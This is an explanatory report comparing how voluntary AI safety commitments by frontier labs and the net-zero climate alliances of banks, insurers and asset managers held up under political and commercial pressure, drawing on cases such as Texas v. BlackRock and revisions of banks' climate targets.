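# How durable voluntary corporate AI safety commitments are under political backlash

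## What counts as a voluntary safety commitment, and what does it mean for one to last?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its own conduct that no law required when the company made it. Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, hold back a model they cannot make safe. Governments asked for several of these promises and announced them, but did not write them into law. So whether the promises last depends largely on whether the companies still want to keep them, or still feel obliged to, once the politics has changed. Earlier corporate promises on climate and social issues have already met organised political opposition in the United States, and their history is the main precedent.

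Voluntary commitments carry no penalty for companies that ignore them, and often nobody monitors them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that a company can stay out, join and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can check. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, written just after a round of pledges in 2024, concluded that companies can break such promises without serious repercussions. A reader objected in a comment that this was too simple, because a company that abandons a pledge looks hypocritical to its staff and to regulators, may face claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading shareholders, and has to dismantle the teams and routines it built around the pledge. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI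 safety*, adds the risk of liability for negligence, since courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Most of these consequences follow only if somebody notices the breach.

### The main AI commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them under safety, security and trust.

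- Safety: the companies would carry out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm), using both their own staff and outsiders, and work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
- Security: they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a model, and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
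- Trust: they would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly what their models can and cannot do, give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Judging a commitment's durability depends on its wording. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is hard to break, because almost any effort satisfies it. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) noted that some promises called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies.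 Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the document archive AGORA, commits companies to manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to say what it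 would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The Seoul text also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. A company that rewrites its approach therefore still complies with what it signed, at least procedurally, unless it makes the change silently.

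A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to tests and safeguards. Its core is usually an if-then commitment. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the "if", or tripwire, is a model's ability to talk a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor even store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire.

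The early frameworks varied in how strictly they tied each risk threshold to a required response. OpenAI graded models from low to critical risk and allowed release only of those rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. Anthropic set AI safety levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and promised to pause when safeguards lagged behind capabilities. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but left itself free to choose safeguards case by case. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies frontier AI models, checked later policies for common components, including capability thresholds, model weight security, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting a release. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

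The Carnegie Endowment presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who think the dangerous capability is imminent and people who doubt that it will ever come, because the doubters can expect to pay for little beyond running tests. But some of the support for such a commitment may therefore rest on the belief that nobody will have to put the expensive safeguards in place soon. If a framework survives for years while no model comes near a tripwire, that is not yet strong evidence of its durability.

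The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is again a form of self-regulation. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

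### ESG, the comparison case

Companies and investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria to judge conduct beyond short-term profit. The label comes from the UN Global Compact's *Who Cares Wins* (2004), which recommended that the financial industry consider such issues when analysing companies and managing money. Banks and investors including Goldman Sachs, HSBC and Morgan Stanley endorsed the report. Pollman (2024), in *The Making and Meaning of ESG*, shows that the people who coined the term never defined it precisely, leaving open whether the aim was to earn more for shareholders, limit the harm that companies do to others, or serve some further social good. Pollman argues that this vagueness helped ESG spread, because very different people could support it, but also exposed it to attack. Trillions of dollars flowed into ESG-labelled products. By 2023 the American backlash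 was so strong that Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, had stopped using the term.

Three parts of the ESG story are relevant to AI. Net-zero alliances are groups of financial firms that pledged to bring the emissions they finance to net zero, usually by 2050. Company pledges are targets a single firm sets for itself, inside or outside an alliance. Fund labels are names or legal categories used to tell investors that a fund follows ESG or sustainability criteria. The White House and Seoul lists look most like alliances, since many companies put their names to one text, and a safety framework looks most like a company pledge. Fund labels have no close counterpart in AI, but they can show what happens to a product's public description once that description becomes a political liability.

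An alliance is distinct from the pledges its members make. UNEP FI, the finance initiative of the UN Environment Programme, says that the guidance and other materials it now hosts, many of them produced by the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector-specific net-zero targets. Those targets belong to the banks, so the end of an alliance does not cancel them, and a bank can drop its own targets even while the alliance is thriving.

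### Standing, compliance and effect

People who say a company has "kept" or "abandoned" a commitment may be talking about whether the promise still stands, whether the company follows it, or whether it changes what the company does.

Anyone can check whether a promise still stands by reading the current text and the list of members. The 2023 commitments are a useful case because the politics around them changed sharply. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was an act of government, and the next administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that this did not cancel the companies' promises.

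Compliance is harder to establish, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed, so a zero means only that the search did not find sufficient public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A low score may therefore mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it did not disclose what it did. Companies might have good reasons not to disclose details about model security in particular.

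Knowing whether a promise changes a company's behaviour requires knowing what the company would have done without it. The White House text describes red-teaming as essential for building successful products. A company that believes this would test its models anyway, so even perfect compliance would not show that the promise had any effect. Changes in a company's public document can also be a poor guide to its conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying that document, so a weaker text does not necessarily mean weaker conduct.

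Here, a commitment is durable if it keeps its content and the company still acts on it after the conditions that favoured it have changed. Whether the commitment has any effect is a separate question, but it determines how much durability matters, since a promise that requires nothing of a company may last for decades.

### Five forms of erosion

Commitments can weaken in at least five ways.

- Leaving a group: a company withdraws from a joint commitment. BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, as ESG Dive (2025) reported.
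- Dissolving a group: the members end the joint body altogether. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to wind itself up in October 2025, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).
- Open revision: a company weakens or replaces a commitment by an announced change to its text. In 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the promise to pause unilaterally, and explained why.
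- Non-performance: the text stands, and the company does not do what it says. Eight of the twenty companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).
- Quiet withdrawal: a company stops honouring, reporting on or mentioning a commitment without announcing that it has ended. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that Anthropic's 2026 revision also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and that the company's account of the revision never identified the change.

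Anthropic appears twice in this list because of a single revision, so changes have to be classified by clause rather than by document. Zhu did this for seven developers, tracing each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and then checking whether the developer's own account disclosed the change. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu cautions that an omission from the public record does not prove a wish to conceal. The people who write a summary of changes may describe only the parts they were working on.

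The number of companies counted as not following through also depends on how much a document must contain to qualify as a safety framework. METR noted in 2025 that IBM and Samsung had published documents similar to safety frameworks in response to the Seoul commitments.

The visibility of a retreat is also a poor measure of its size. A bank that leaves an alliance makes news even if it keeps all its targets, but a company that changes "will" to "may" in the middle of a long policy probably does not make news.

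### Political backlash and other reasons to retreat

Political backlash is pressure on a company from officials, parties or organised movements because of a commitment it has made. Political scientists tend to use the term more narrowly. In *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020), backlash must aim to return to an earlier social condition, have goals and tactics that break with the usual rules, and reach far enough to enter mainstream debate. The broader definition suits corporate promises better, since a company threatened with investigation has the same problem whether or not the official making the threat wants to restore the past. American lawmakers' allegation that membership of the banking alliance broke antitrust law was backlash in the broader sense, because their complaint was about the commitment itself.

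Withdrawing government support for safety is different from penalising companies for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that Executive Order 14179, issued in January 2025, revoked earlier federal requirements on AI safety and so reduced the outside constraint on AI companies. The order did not penalise any company for having a safety framework. The distinction matters because a commitment that lapses once official support ends was weaker than one that gives way only under threat.

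Commercial competition can lead companies to retreat from safety commitments without any politician's involvement. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies may be better off if all are careful, but one that cuts corners moves faster and spends less, which puts pressure on the others to follow. Even a monopolist would have a financial reason to retreat, because secure storage, testing and delay are expensive. The public can also press companies for more safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such a campaign is political and may be very unwelcome to the companies, but it is not backlash against their safety commitments.

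In practice, several of these forces tend to act together. In 2018, after employees protested a military contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. By then it had taken part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and had fired employees who protested it. The change could be a response to rivals, a pursuit of government customers, an adjustment to a new administration, or an honest change of mind about national security. Wildeford allows that the shift may have been merited. Nothing in that account shows an official pressing Google to drop the pledge, so the date alone doesn't justify counting the case as backlash.

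A company's own explanation for changing a commitment may not reveal the real reason. A company that yields to politicians has reasons to call the decision a business matter, and one that wants to save money may blame the political climate. Some revisions also correct real mistakes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that companies may have learned that their first commitments were badly calibrated, but that outsiders can hardly tell such corrections from weakening when the company gives no reasons.

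The causes also reinforce one another. If a government loses interest in safety, a company risks less by dropping its safeguards, which puts more competitive pressure on its rivals to drop theirs. Politics would then have caused the rivals' retreat, even though each could truthfully cite competition. Comparing companies that share a market but answer to different politicians can help separate the causes, but not always. TerraDaily reported that Canadian and Japanese lenders left the banking alliance after six large American banks quit. Those lenders may also have feared American politicians, if they did business in the United States, or they may have seen little point in an alliance without its largest American members.

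## Why did the climate alliances of banks, insurers and fund managers break up?

The alliances broke up mainly because American officials made membership risky, and because each departure gave the remaining members less reason to stay. Republican attorneys general, members of Congress and state legislators aimed much of their pressure at joint promises, so a firm could hope to escape some of it by leaving, even if it kept its own targets. Energy prices, fossil fuel profits and doubts that the targets were achievable probably mattered too, but they explain the order and timing of the exits less well.

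### What the firms signed in Glasgow

Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, assembled the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), an umbrella for separate alliances of banks, insurers, asset managers (firms that invest money for clients) and asset owners such as pension funds. On 3 November 2021, during the UN climate summit in Glasgow, the organisers announced that GFANZ had over 450 member firms in 45 countries with more than $130 trillion in assets, according to UNFCCC's *Global Finance Ministers Discuss Transition to Net Zero* (2021). That was about 40% of the world's financial assets, according to UN News' *COP26*.

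Members committed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and to deliver their fair share of a 50% cut within the decade. They had to set near-term targets within 12 to 18 months of joining, review their targets every five years, and report their progress and financed emissions each year.

The $130 trillion measured the firms' size, not how much they would spend on clean energy. Linklaters' *COP26* noted concerns that the money was already in other investments and would be hard to move. Carney and his co-chair Michael Bloomberg also wrote that GFANZ needed governments to set clear and credible climate policies. The members had therefore promised a result that depended heavily on what others did.

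Within a year, the first dispute arose over how binding the promise was. In June 2022 Race to Zero, the UN campaign that approved GFANZ's membership criteria, announced that financial firms would have to restrict their support for unabated fossil fuel projects (those that don't capture their emissions). By September several American banks were warning that antitrust concerns might force them to leave (Rives and Barrett, 2023). Race to Zero quickly softened the wording. GFANZ also stopped requiring its members to join the campaign, according to BusinessGreen's *GFANZ cuts partnership with UN's Race to Zero campaign*. In December 2022 Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, left the asset managers' alliance, saying it wanted to make clear that it spoke independently.

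### The insurers

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance was the first to collapse. Eight European insurers founded it in July 2021, and no American insurer ever joined. In January 2023 it published a protocol that required members to adopt one of its climate targets by that summer and three by summer 2024. Munich Re left on 31 March, citing antitrust risk, and Zurich followed within days.

Twenty-three Republican attorneys general wrote to the remaining members on 15 May 2023, questioning whether the alliance was legal and demanding their communications about it (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023). More than a dozen insurers left in the next three weeks. Rives and Barrett counted 30 members in March and 14 on 7 June, when Aviva and Generali were the only two remaining founders out of eight. The alliance had 11 members at the end, according to Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*. In April 2024 the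 UN Environment Programme (UNEP) replaced it with a discussion forum (UNEP, *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition*, 2024).

The letter cannot have caused the first two exits, because the American state attorneys general who wrote it cited those exits as evidence that insurers were recognising the problem. But it probably caused many of the later ones and so helped to break up the alliance, even though the alliance had no American members. Many of the European insurers that left earned a significant share of their premiums in the United States, where each state has its own insurance regulator. UNEP's *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* likewise linked members' decisions to stay or leave to "recent discussions within the United States", particularly for those with significant American business.

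### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors who press about 170 of the world's largest emitters to cut their emissions. In its first phase, members mostly asked companies to disclose climate risks. In the second phase, which began in June 2023, the coalition called on members to get companies to carry out transition plans. It also called on members to engage with policymakers and, in some cases, to publish details of their talks with companies.

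That December the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street for documents about what it called "collusive agreements", S&P Global reported. In February 2024 the investment arms of JPMorgan and State Street left the coalition, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. These decisions removed nearly $14 trillion of assets from the coalition, according to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024). The asset manager PIMCO also left.

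None of the three largest firms cited politics. JPMorgan said it had built its own team for dealing with companies, and State Street said the new demands were inconsistent with its independence. BlackRock said that committing all its clients' assets to the second phase of Climate Action 100+ would raise legal considerations, particularly in the United States. Richard Fields, a consultant at Russell Reynolds, thought it hard to say whether the firms had given in to pressure, but saw some overlap between their reasons and Republican complaints. Climate Action 100+ (2024) replied that its members had always made their own decisions and that the second phase followed naturally from the first.

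BlackRock kept its non-American business in Climate Action 100+, so its move is easier to explain by American law than by a loss of interest in climate risk. The coalition also survived the departure of the large firms. When they left, it had more than 700 members, including 60 recent recruits, and it was still publishing progress reports in January 2026.

### The banks

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance grew from 43 banks in 2021 to nearly 150 at its peak. In April 2024 it extended its rules beyond lending to capital markets work, such as helping companies issue shares and bonds. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Between late December and early January, before the inauguration, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase all left.

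Canada's largest banks had followed by the end of January. Australia's Macquarie left in February and a large Japanese bank soon afterwards, according to Eco-Business' *DBS doubles down on climate goals; updates transition finance framework*. By April the alliance had 128 banks with $47 trillion in assets, down from over 140 banks and $74 trillion in 2024, ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* reported. Membership had fallen by about a tenth and total assets by more than a third.

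The alliance responded by loosening its rules. The 2024 guidelines had said that banks "shall" set a 2050 target consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, so a bank had to comply or explain why it didn't. Under the version approved in April 2025, banks "should" set a target that supports net zero and the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty that aims to keep warming well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. The alliance's chair said about 90% of members supported the changes, but each bank's vote remained secret. The Dutch bank Triodos left the same day because it considered the new rules too weak, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*.

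The alliance weakened its rules, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in July and August 2025. On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's work and asked members to vote on replacing it with guidance, which UNEP FI (2025) presented as the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Only the guidance remains in late 2026, and a new edition has removed all references to the alliance and its signatories, as ESG Dive noted.

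### The asset managers

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative began in late 2020 and had 330 signatories with $57.5 trillion by October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative*. At one time 18 of the 20 largest American asset managers belonged to it. BlackRock left in January 2025, citing confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials, as SDG News recounts. Within days the initiative suspended its activities. It stopped tracking whether signatories were keeping their promises and removed the commitment statement, the list of signatories and their targets from its website, according to Ropes & Gray's *NZAM Updates Signatory Requirements*.

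Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the initiative announced it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050. One reason the initiative gave was that circumstances differ between countries. Manifest says a key factor in the consultation was that some governments have net-zero target dates later than 2050.

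The initiative relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 signatories and seven commitments instead of ten. Signatories still set their own targets and report on them annually, and targets they had already disclosed remained valid unless they asked for a review (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). BlackRock and Vanguard stayed out. State Street joined only through its European entities, and T. Rowe Price and Wellington only through their European and British ones (Marsh, 2026, *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance*). As of late 2026, the initiative has most of its former number of signatories, but it has lost its largest American members and the target date that was a large part of its commitment.

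GFANZ changed in a similar way. According to Nelson's *GFANZ restructures and shifts focus as more firms leave sub-alliances*, its leaders dropped the requirement to align with the Paris Agreement and opened participation to any financial institution working to mobilise money for the energy transition. By June 2026, GFANZ was publishing case studies on how to finance adaptation to climate change (GFANZ, 2026).

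### How American officials raised the cost of membership

The attorneys general argued that setting a joint climate target is a form of collusion.

1. Insurers compete with one another, so the law restricts what they may agree on.
2. By joining the alliance, they agreed to a protocol with required targets. One option was to cut the emissions associated with their insurance by 34–60% by 2030. Another was to get all their clients to set science-based targets by 2040.
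3. To meet such targets, insurers would have to impose climate conditions on customers or turn some of them away.
4. One insurer may choose its customers, but competitors with a large share of the market who agree to shun the same customers may be running an illegal boycott.
5. The conditions would raise costs for energy companies and others, and so raise prices for consumers.

The protocol included disclaimers that it was non-binding and that members should act independently. The attorneys general dismissed these as meaningless, because legality depends on what competitors agree and do. They added that turning down customers over emissions could break state insurance laws, which in Utah and Louisiana allow insurers to treat customers differently only for reasons related to risk or cost.

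Lawyers at Mayer Brown, whom Rives and Barrett quote, advised that an optional code of conduct raises fewer antitrust concerns than a compulsory standard. So features such as deadlines, required targets and penalties make a joint promise more credible, but also make it look more like an illegal agreement. A firm that pursues the same target alone faces much less antitrust risk.

Congressional subpoenas add to the pressure even when no charges follow, because the recipient has to find and hand over internal documents that may embarrass it or help others sue it.

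States can also withdraw their own business. A 2021 Texas law, Senate Bill 13, bars state entities from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how Texas blacklisted BlackRock and later readmitted it. In May 2026, BlackRock's chief executive joined the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Unlike the antitrust theory, this kind of pressure does not require a state to show that a company agreed on its investment policy with anyone else.

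### Texas v. BlackRock

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in a federal court in Texas. The three firms owned large stakes in competing coal producers, and the states alleged that they used their shares and votes to press the producers to cut output together. A coal company that cuts output alone normally loses customers to its rivals, but if all the producers cut output, the price rises. The states cited participation in Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative as evidence that the three investors had an agreement.

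By August 2025, 13 states were suing, and that month the judge let most of the case proceed. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarises the reasoning. The Clayton Act restricts share purchases that may lessen competition. It exempts passive investors, but the judge found that the three firms did not qualify at this stage. On the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade, the judge relied on parallel conduct, such as joining a climate initiative in the same period, and on signs of coordination, including the firms' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change".

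In this kind of ruling, the judge decides only whether the states' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. According to ESG Today, the judge acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, called the circumstantial evidence "a close call", and said the states might fail to prove their case.

Vanguard settled the states' lawsuit in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied breaking the law. For five years it may not urge a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors, and stay out of any organisation that requires members to make climate commitments. The states had sued Vanguard even though it had never joined Climate Action 100+ and had left the asset managers' initiative almost two years earlier.

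BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss claims based on electricity prices, arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and a household's bill. The states opposed the request in April. The two firms filed a further argument on 5 May, the latest filing in the case according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The court has not yet decided whether the firms broke antitrust law.

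### Is a joint climate target collusion?

The states' best argument is that good motives do not excuse an agreement between competitors. The investors joined groups that publicly committed to use shareholdings to reduce emissions, and burning less coal is an obvious way to do that. They acted on the commitment, for instance by voting against directors of coal companies that disclosed too little about climate risk. The states allege that coal output fell and prices rose in some markets between 2019 and 2022. The federal government filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025. American Republicans are not the only people suspicious of collective boycotts. Ronan Scanlan, a former official at Britain's competition authority, told Rives and Barrett that such boycotts are a problem in any jurisdiction.

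The investors' best argument is that the states have not shown that the investors agreed to cut coal output or caused it to fall. Members of both groups set their own strategies and cast their own votes. BlackRock says that demand from coal-fired power plants had been declining for years. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) attributes the decline to cheaper renewable energy. It argues that the firms should win on appeal, partly because the First Amendment protects their right to express beliefs through investment. Asking a company to disclose its climate risks is also very different from telling it to mine less coal, and at a hearing in June 2025 the judge questioned whether such requests were enough to sustain the case. In Europe, antitrust regulators have said in guidance that their rules do not prevent sustainability agreements between competitors,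 though companies still have to be careful.

The coal case looks weakest on causation, since so many other factors were pushing coal production down. The complaint against the insurers was in one respect stronger, because the attorneys general could point to a written protocol with required targets, but the alliance dissolved before any court could rule on it. For a firm deciding whether to stay in an alliance, the eventual ruling may matter less than the burden of being sued, because a lawsuit could bring years of legal fees, document searches and damages, and the benefits of membership were modest.

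### Why the exits came in waves

Many of the exits came in clusters, probably because each firm was watching the others as well as weighing these risks itself. If each had decided separately, the exits might have been spread over several years. To see how exits can cluster, suppose that an alliance has ten banks, and that each will leave once a certain number of others have left.

| Banks | Number of others that must leave first |
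|---|---|
| A | 1 at first, 0 once officials threaten it |
| B and C | 1 |
| D, E and F | 3 |
| G, H and I | 6 |
| J | Stays regardless |

Suppose an alliance has nine banks, and every bank that might leave is waiting for others to go first. Officials then threaten bank A, and it leaves. B and C follow, and three departures are enough for D, E and F to leave. With six gone, G, H and I leave too, so threatening one bank has emptied the alliance. If D, E and F had been waiting for four departures, the exits would have stopped at three and the alliance would have kept six members. The banks are almost equally committed in both cases, so an alliance's collapse is weak evidence of how committed its typical member was.

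A bank's decision to leave might depend on how many others have already left. A large group spreads political attention across its members, so those who remain become easier targets as it shrinks. Leaving also attracts less criticism when many others have done so, and the alliance becomes less useful as it loses members. Barclays gave this last reason when it left in August 2025, saying that with most of the global banks gone the organisation "no longer has the membership to support our transition", according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

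However, the six American banks all faced the same change of government, so they might have left within weeks of one another even if none had been watching the others. The later exits of banks based outside the United States are better evidence that some banks left because others had, though those banks may also have feared American officials.

The asset managers' initiative may have survived partly because it suspended itself quickly. It took its list of signatories offline and put its commitments on hold, so managers had less reason to resign and could not easily count how many others had left. When it reopened, they had to decide whether to sign a softer promise rather than whether to leave a shrinking group. The number of firms that signed was about three-quarters of the peak membership.

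### Energy prices, profits and doubts about the targets

Economic conditions had also changed since Glasgow. Marsh lists higher inflation and concerns about energy security alongside the political attacks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up fuel prices and made fossil fuel investments more profitable. This may have weakened members' attachment to the alliances and made them more willing to leave when the political pressure came, but it doesn't appear to have been the main cause. If it had been, the exits should have begun in 2022, and probably in Europe, where the shock was worse. Instead, the banking and asset managers' alliances were at or near their largest in 2024, and American banks led the exits.

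Fossil fuel profits are harder to rule out as a cause, because they grew more attractive while the politics were changing. Trump campaigned on more oil and gas drilling, which promised business for the banks that finance it. Bernd reports that BlackRock is now investing in data centres in Texas and the gas plants that power them. A firm with such opportunities has a commercial reason to avoid a group that might criticise it for taking them. But the alliances gave members considerable freedom over their own strategies, so a bank that wanted to finance more gas did not necessarily have to resign. The profit motive is therefore a better explanation for wanting weaker targets than for leaving a group that had just weakened them.

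Doubts that the targets could be met clearly influenced the rules. The banking alliance's chair said the 2025 changes reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy, according to *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025). A bank can hardly bring the emissions it finances to net zero if its customers keep burning fuel, and the United States was retreating from the government policies that Carney and Bloomberg had called for. These doubts are a respectable reason to loosen a target, and some members surely held them sincerely, but the doubts do not explain why HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the alliance had loosened its rules.

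The alliances may also have contributed to the breakup by becoming stricter. Munich Re left about two months after the insurers' protocol was published. The large American fund managers left Climate Action 100+ eight months after its second phase began, and the American banks left their alliance eight months after it extended its rules to capital markets. Stricter rules made the promise harder to keep and also increased the antitrust risk, so the timing cannot show which of the two mattered more to the firms.

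## Did companies keep their own climate promises after the backlash?

Companies that left a climate alliance usually kept their own goals. Most large companies with a net-zero target still have one in late 2026, including Citigroup, one of the American banks that quit the banking alliance. But several banks have dropped or loosened shorter-term, more specific promises, and the most detailed study of bank lending suggests that even pledges that remained in place had little effect.

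### The six American banks

On 28 February 2025, about two months after leaving the alliance, Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050 and its interim 2030 goals. The other five large banks still had their goals that March, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Ben Cushing, the Sierra Club's sustainable finance campaign director, considered these internal commitments far more important than alliance membership. The five banks have since taken different approaches to their goals.

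- Goldman Sachs said on leaving the alliance that its 2050 goal and sector targets remained in place, according to ESG Today's *Goldman Sachs Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance*. In December 2025 it dropped its commitment to "generally forgo" direct financing of new coal mines, Arctic oil projects, and coal plants without carbon capture. Such projects now go through a closer environmental and social review instead, as ShareAction's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026) explains. The bank still has a target for the emissions intensity of its energy portfolio.
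- JPMorgan Chase backed away in October 2025 from its pledge to cut the carbon footprint of its own offices, branches and data centres by 40% by 2030, according to Trellis' *Why JPMorgan dropped its 2030 emissions reduction goal*. It has also dropped its commitments against funding coal and Arctic drilling, RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos 2026* (2026) reports. JPMorgan Chase's *Carbon Compass*, the bank's guide to its climate targets, still lists 2030 targets for its lending portfolio.
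- Citi still had its 2050 goal in July 2026, according to ESG Dive. Its 2030 targets for ten sectors also stand, but its latest report leaves out progress against them, as Trellis' *Citi refines $1 trillion 'sustainable finance' pledge* (2026) noted. The previous figures had shown mixed progress.
- Morgan Stanley still restricted project finance for coal and Arctic oil in April 2026, in ShareAction's comparison of the banks.
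- Bank of America had committed about half of its promised $1.5 trillion of sustainable finance by December 2025, according to Trellis. This is a promise to fund certain things, so the bank can keep it without lending any less to oil companies.

Goldman's old rule was already weak because the bank could make exceptions case by case. ShareAction, a campaign group that urged shareholders to vote against Goldman's chief executive over the change, called the old rule limited but meaningful. A loan for a new coal mine would at least have looked like an exception to that rule, but under the new policy outsiders can no longer tell which projects the bank considers unacceptable.

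The 2030 targets that survive at these banks mostly limit carbon intensity, which is emissions per unit of something such as energy produced. A bank can meet an intensity target while its oil and gas business grows. Suppose a bank finances 100 units of fossil energy and 100 units of zero-carbon energy, and a few years later it finances 120 and 180. Fossil energy has fallen from 50% to 40% of the total, so the portfolio's carbon intensity has fallen by a fifth, but the bank is financing a fifth more fossil energy than before.

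### Banks outside the United States

Two of Canada's largest banks, RBC and Scotiabank, retired their 2030 targets for carbon-intensive sectors in 2026, but RBC kept its 2050 goal while Scotiabank gave it up, according to ESG Today's *Scotiabank, RBC Drop Financed Emissions Goals*. Marsh (2026), in *RBC, Scotiabank Scrap Emissions Targets for Oil and Gas Lending*, reported that Scotiabank's reasons included changes to American climate legislation and the absence of Canadian emissions caps. Those reasons are complaints about missing government support and do not show that anyone threatened the bank.

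HSBC kept its 2050 goal but stopped aiming for net-zero emissions across the group by 2030, and it replaced fixed sector targets with ranges, according to finews.asia's *HSBC Loosens Net-Zero Goals in Updated Plan*. A range is easier to meet because a bank that reaches only the weaker end has still met the target.

Some of these changes are more serious than others. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board, distinguishes three kinds. A technical recalibration changes the baseline or calculation method but keeps the same ambition. A feasibility reset sets a later date or lower level because the original assumptions failed. A strategic retreat reduces the ambition or drops the target without a credible replacement. HSBC's ranges look like a feasibility reset, while Scotiabank's decision to drop its 2050 goal looks more like a retreat.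 But the classification depends partly on whether the company's assumptions really failed, and outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for that.

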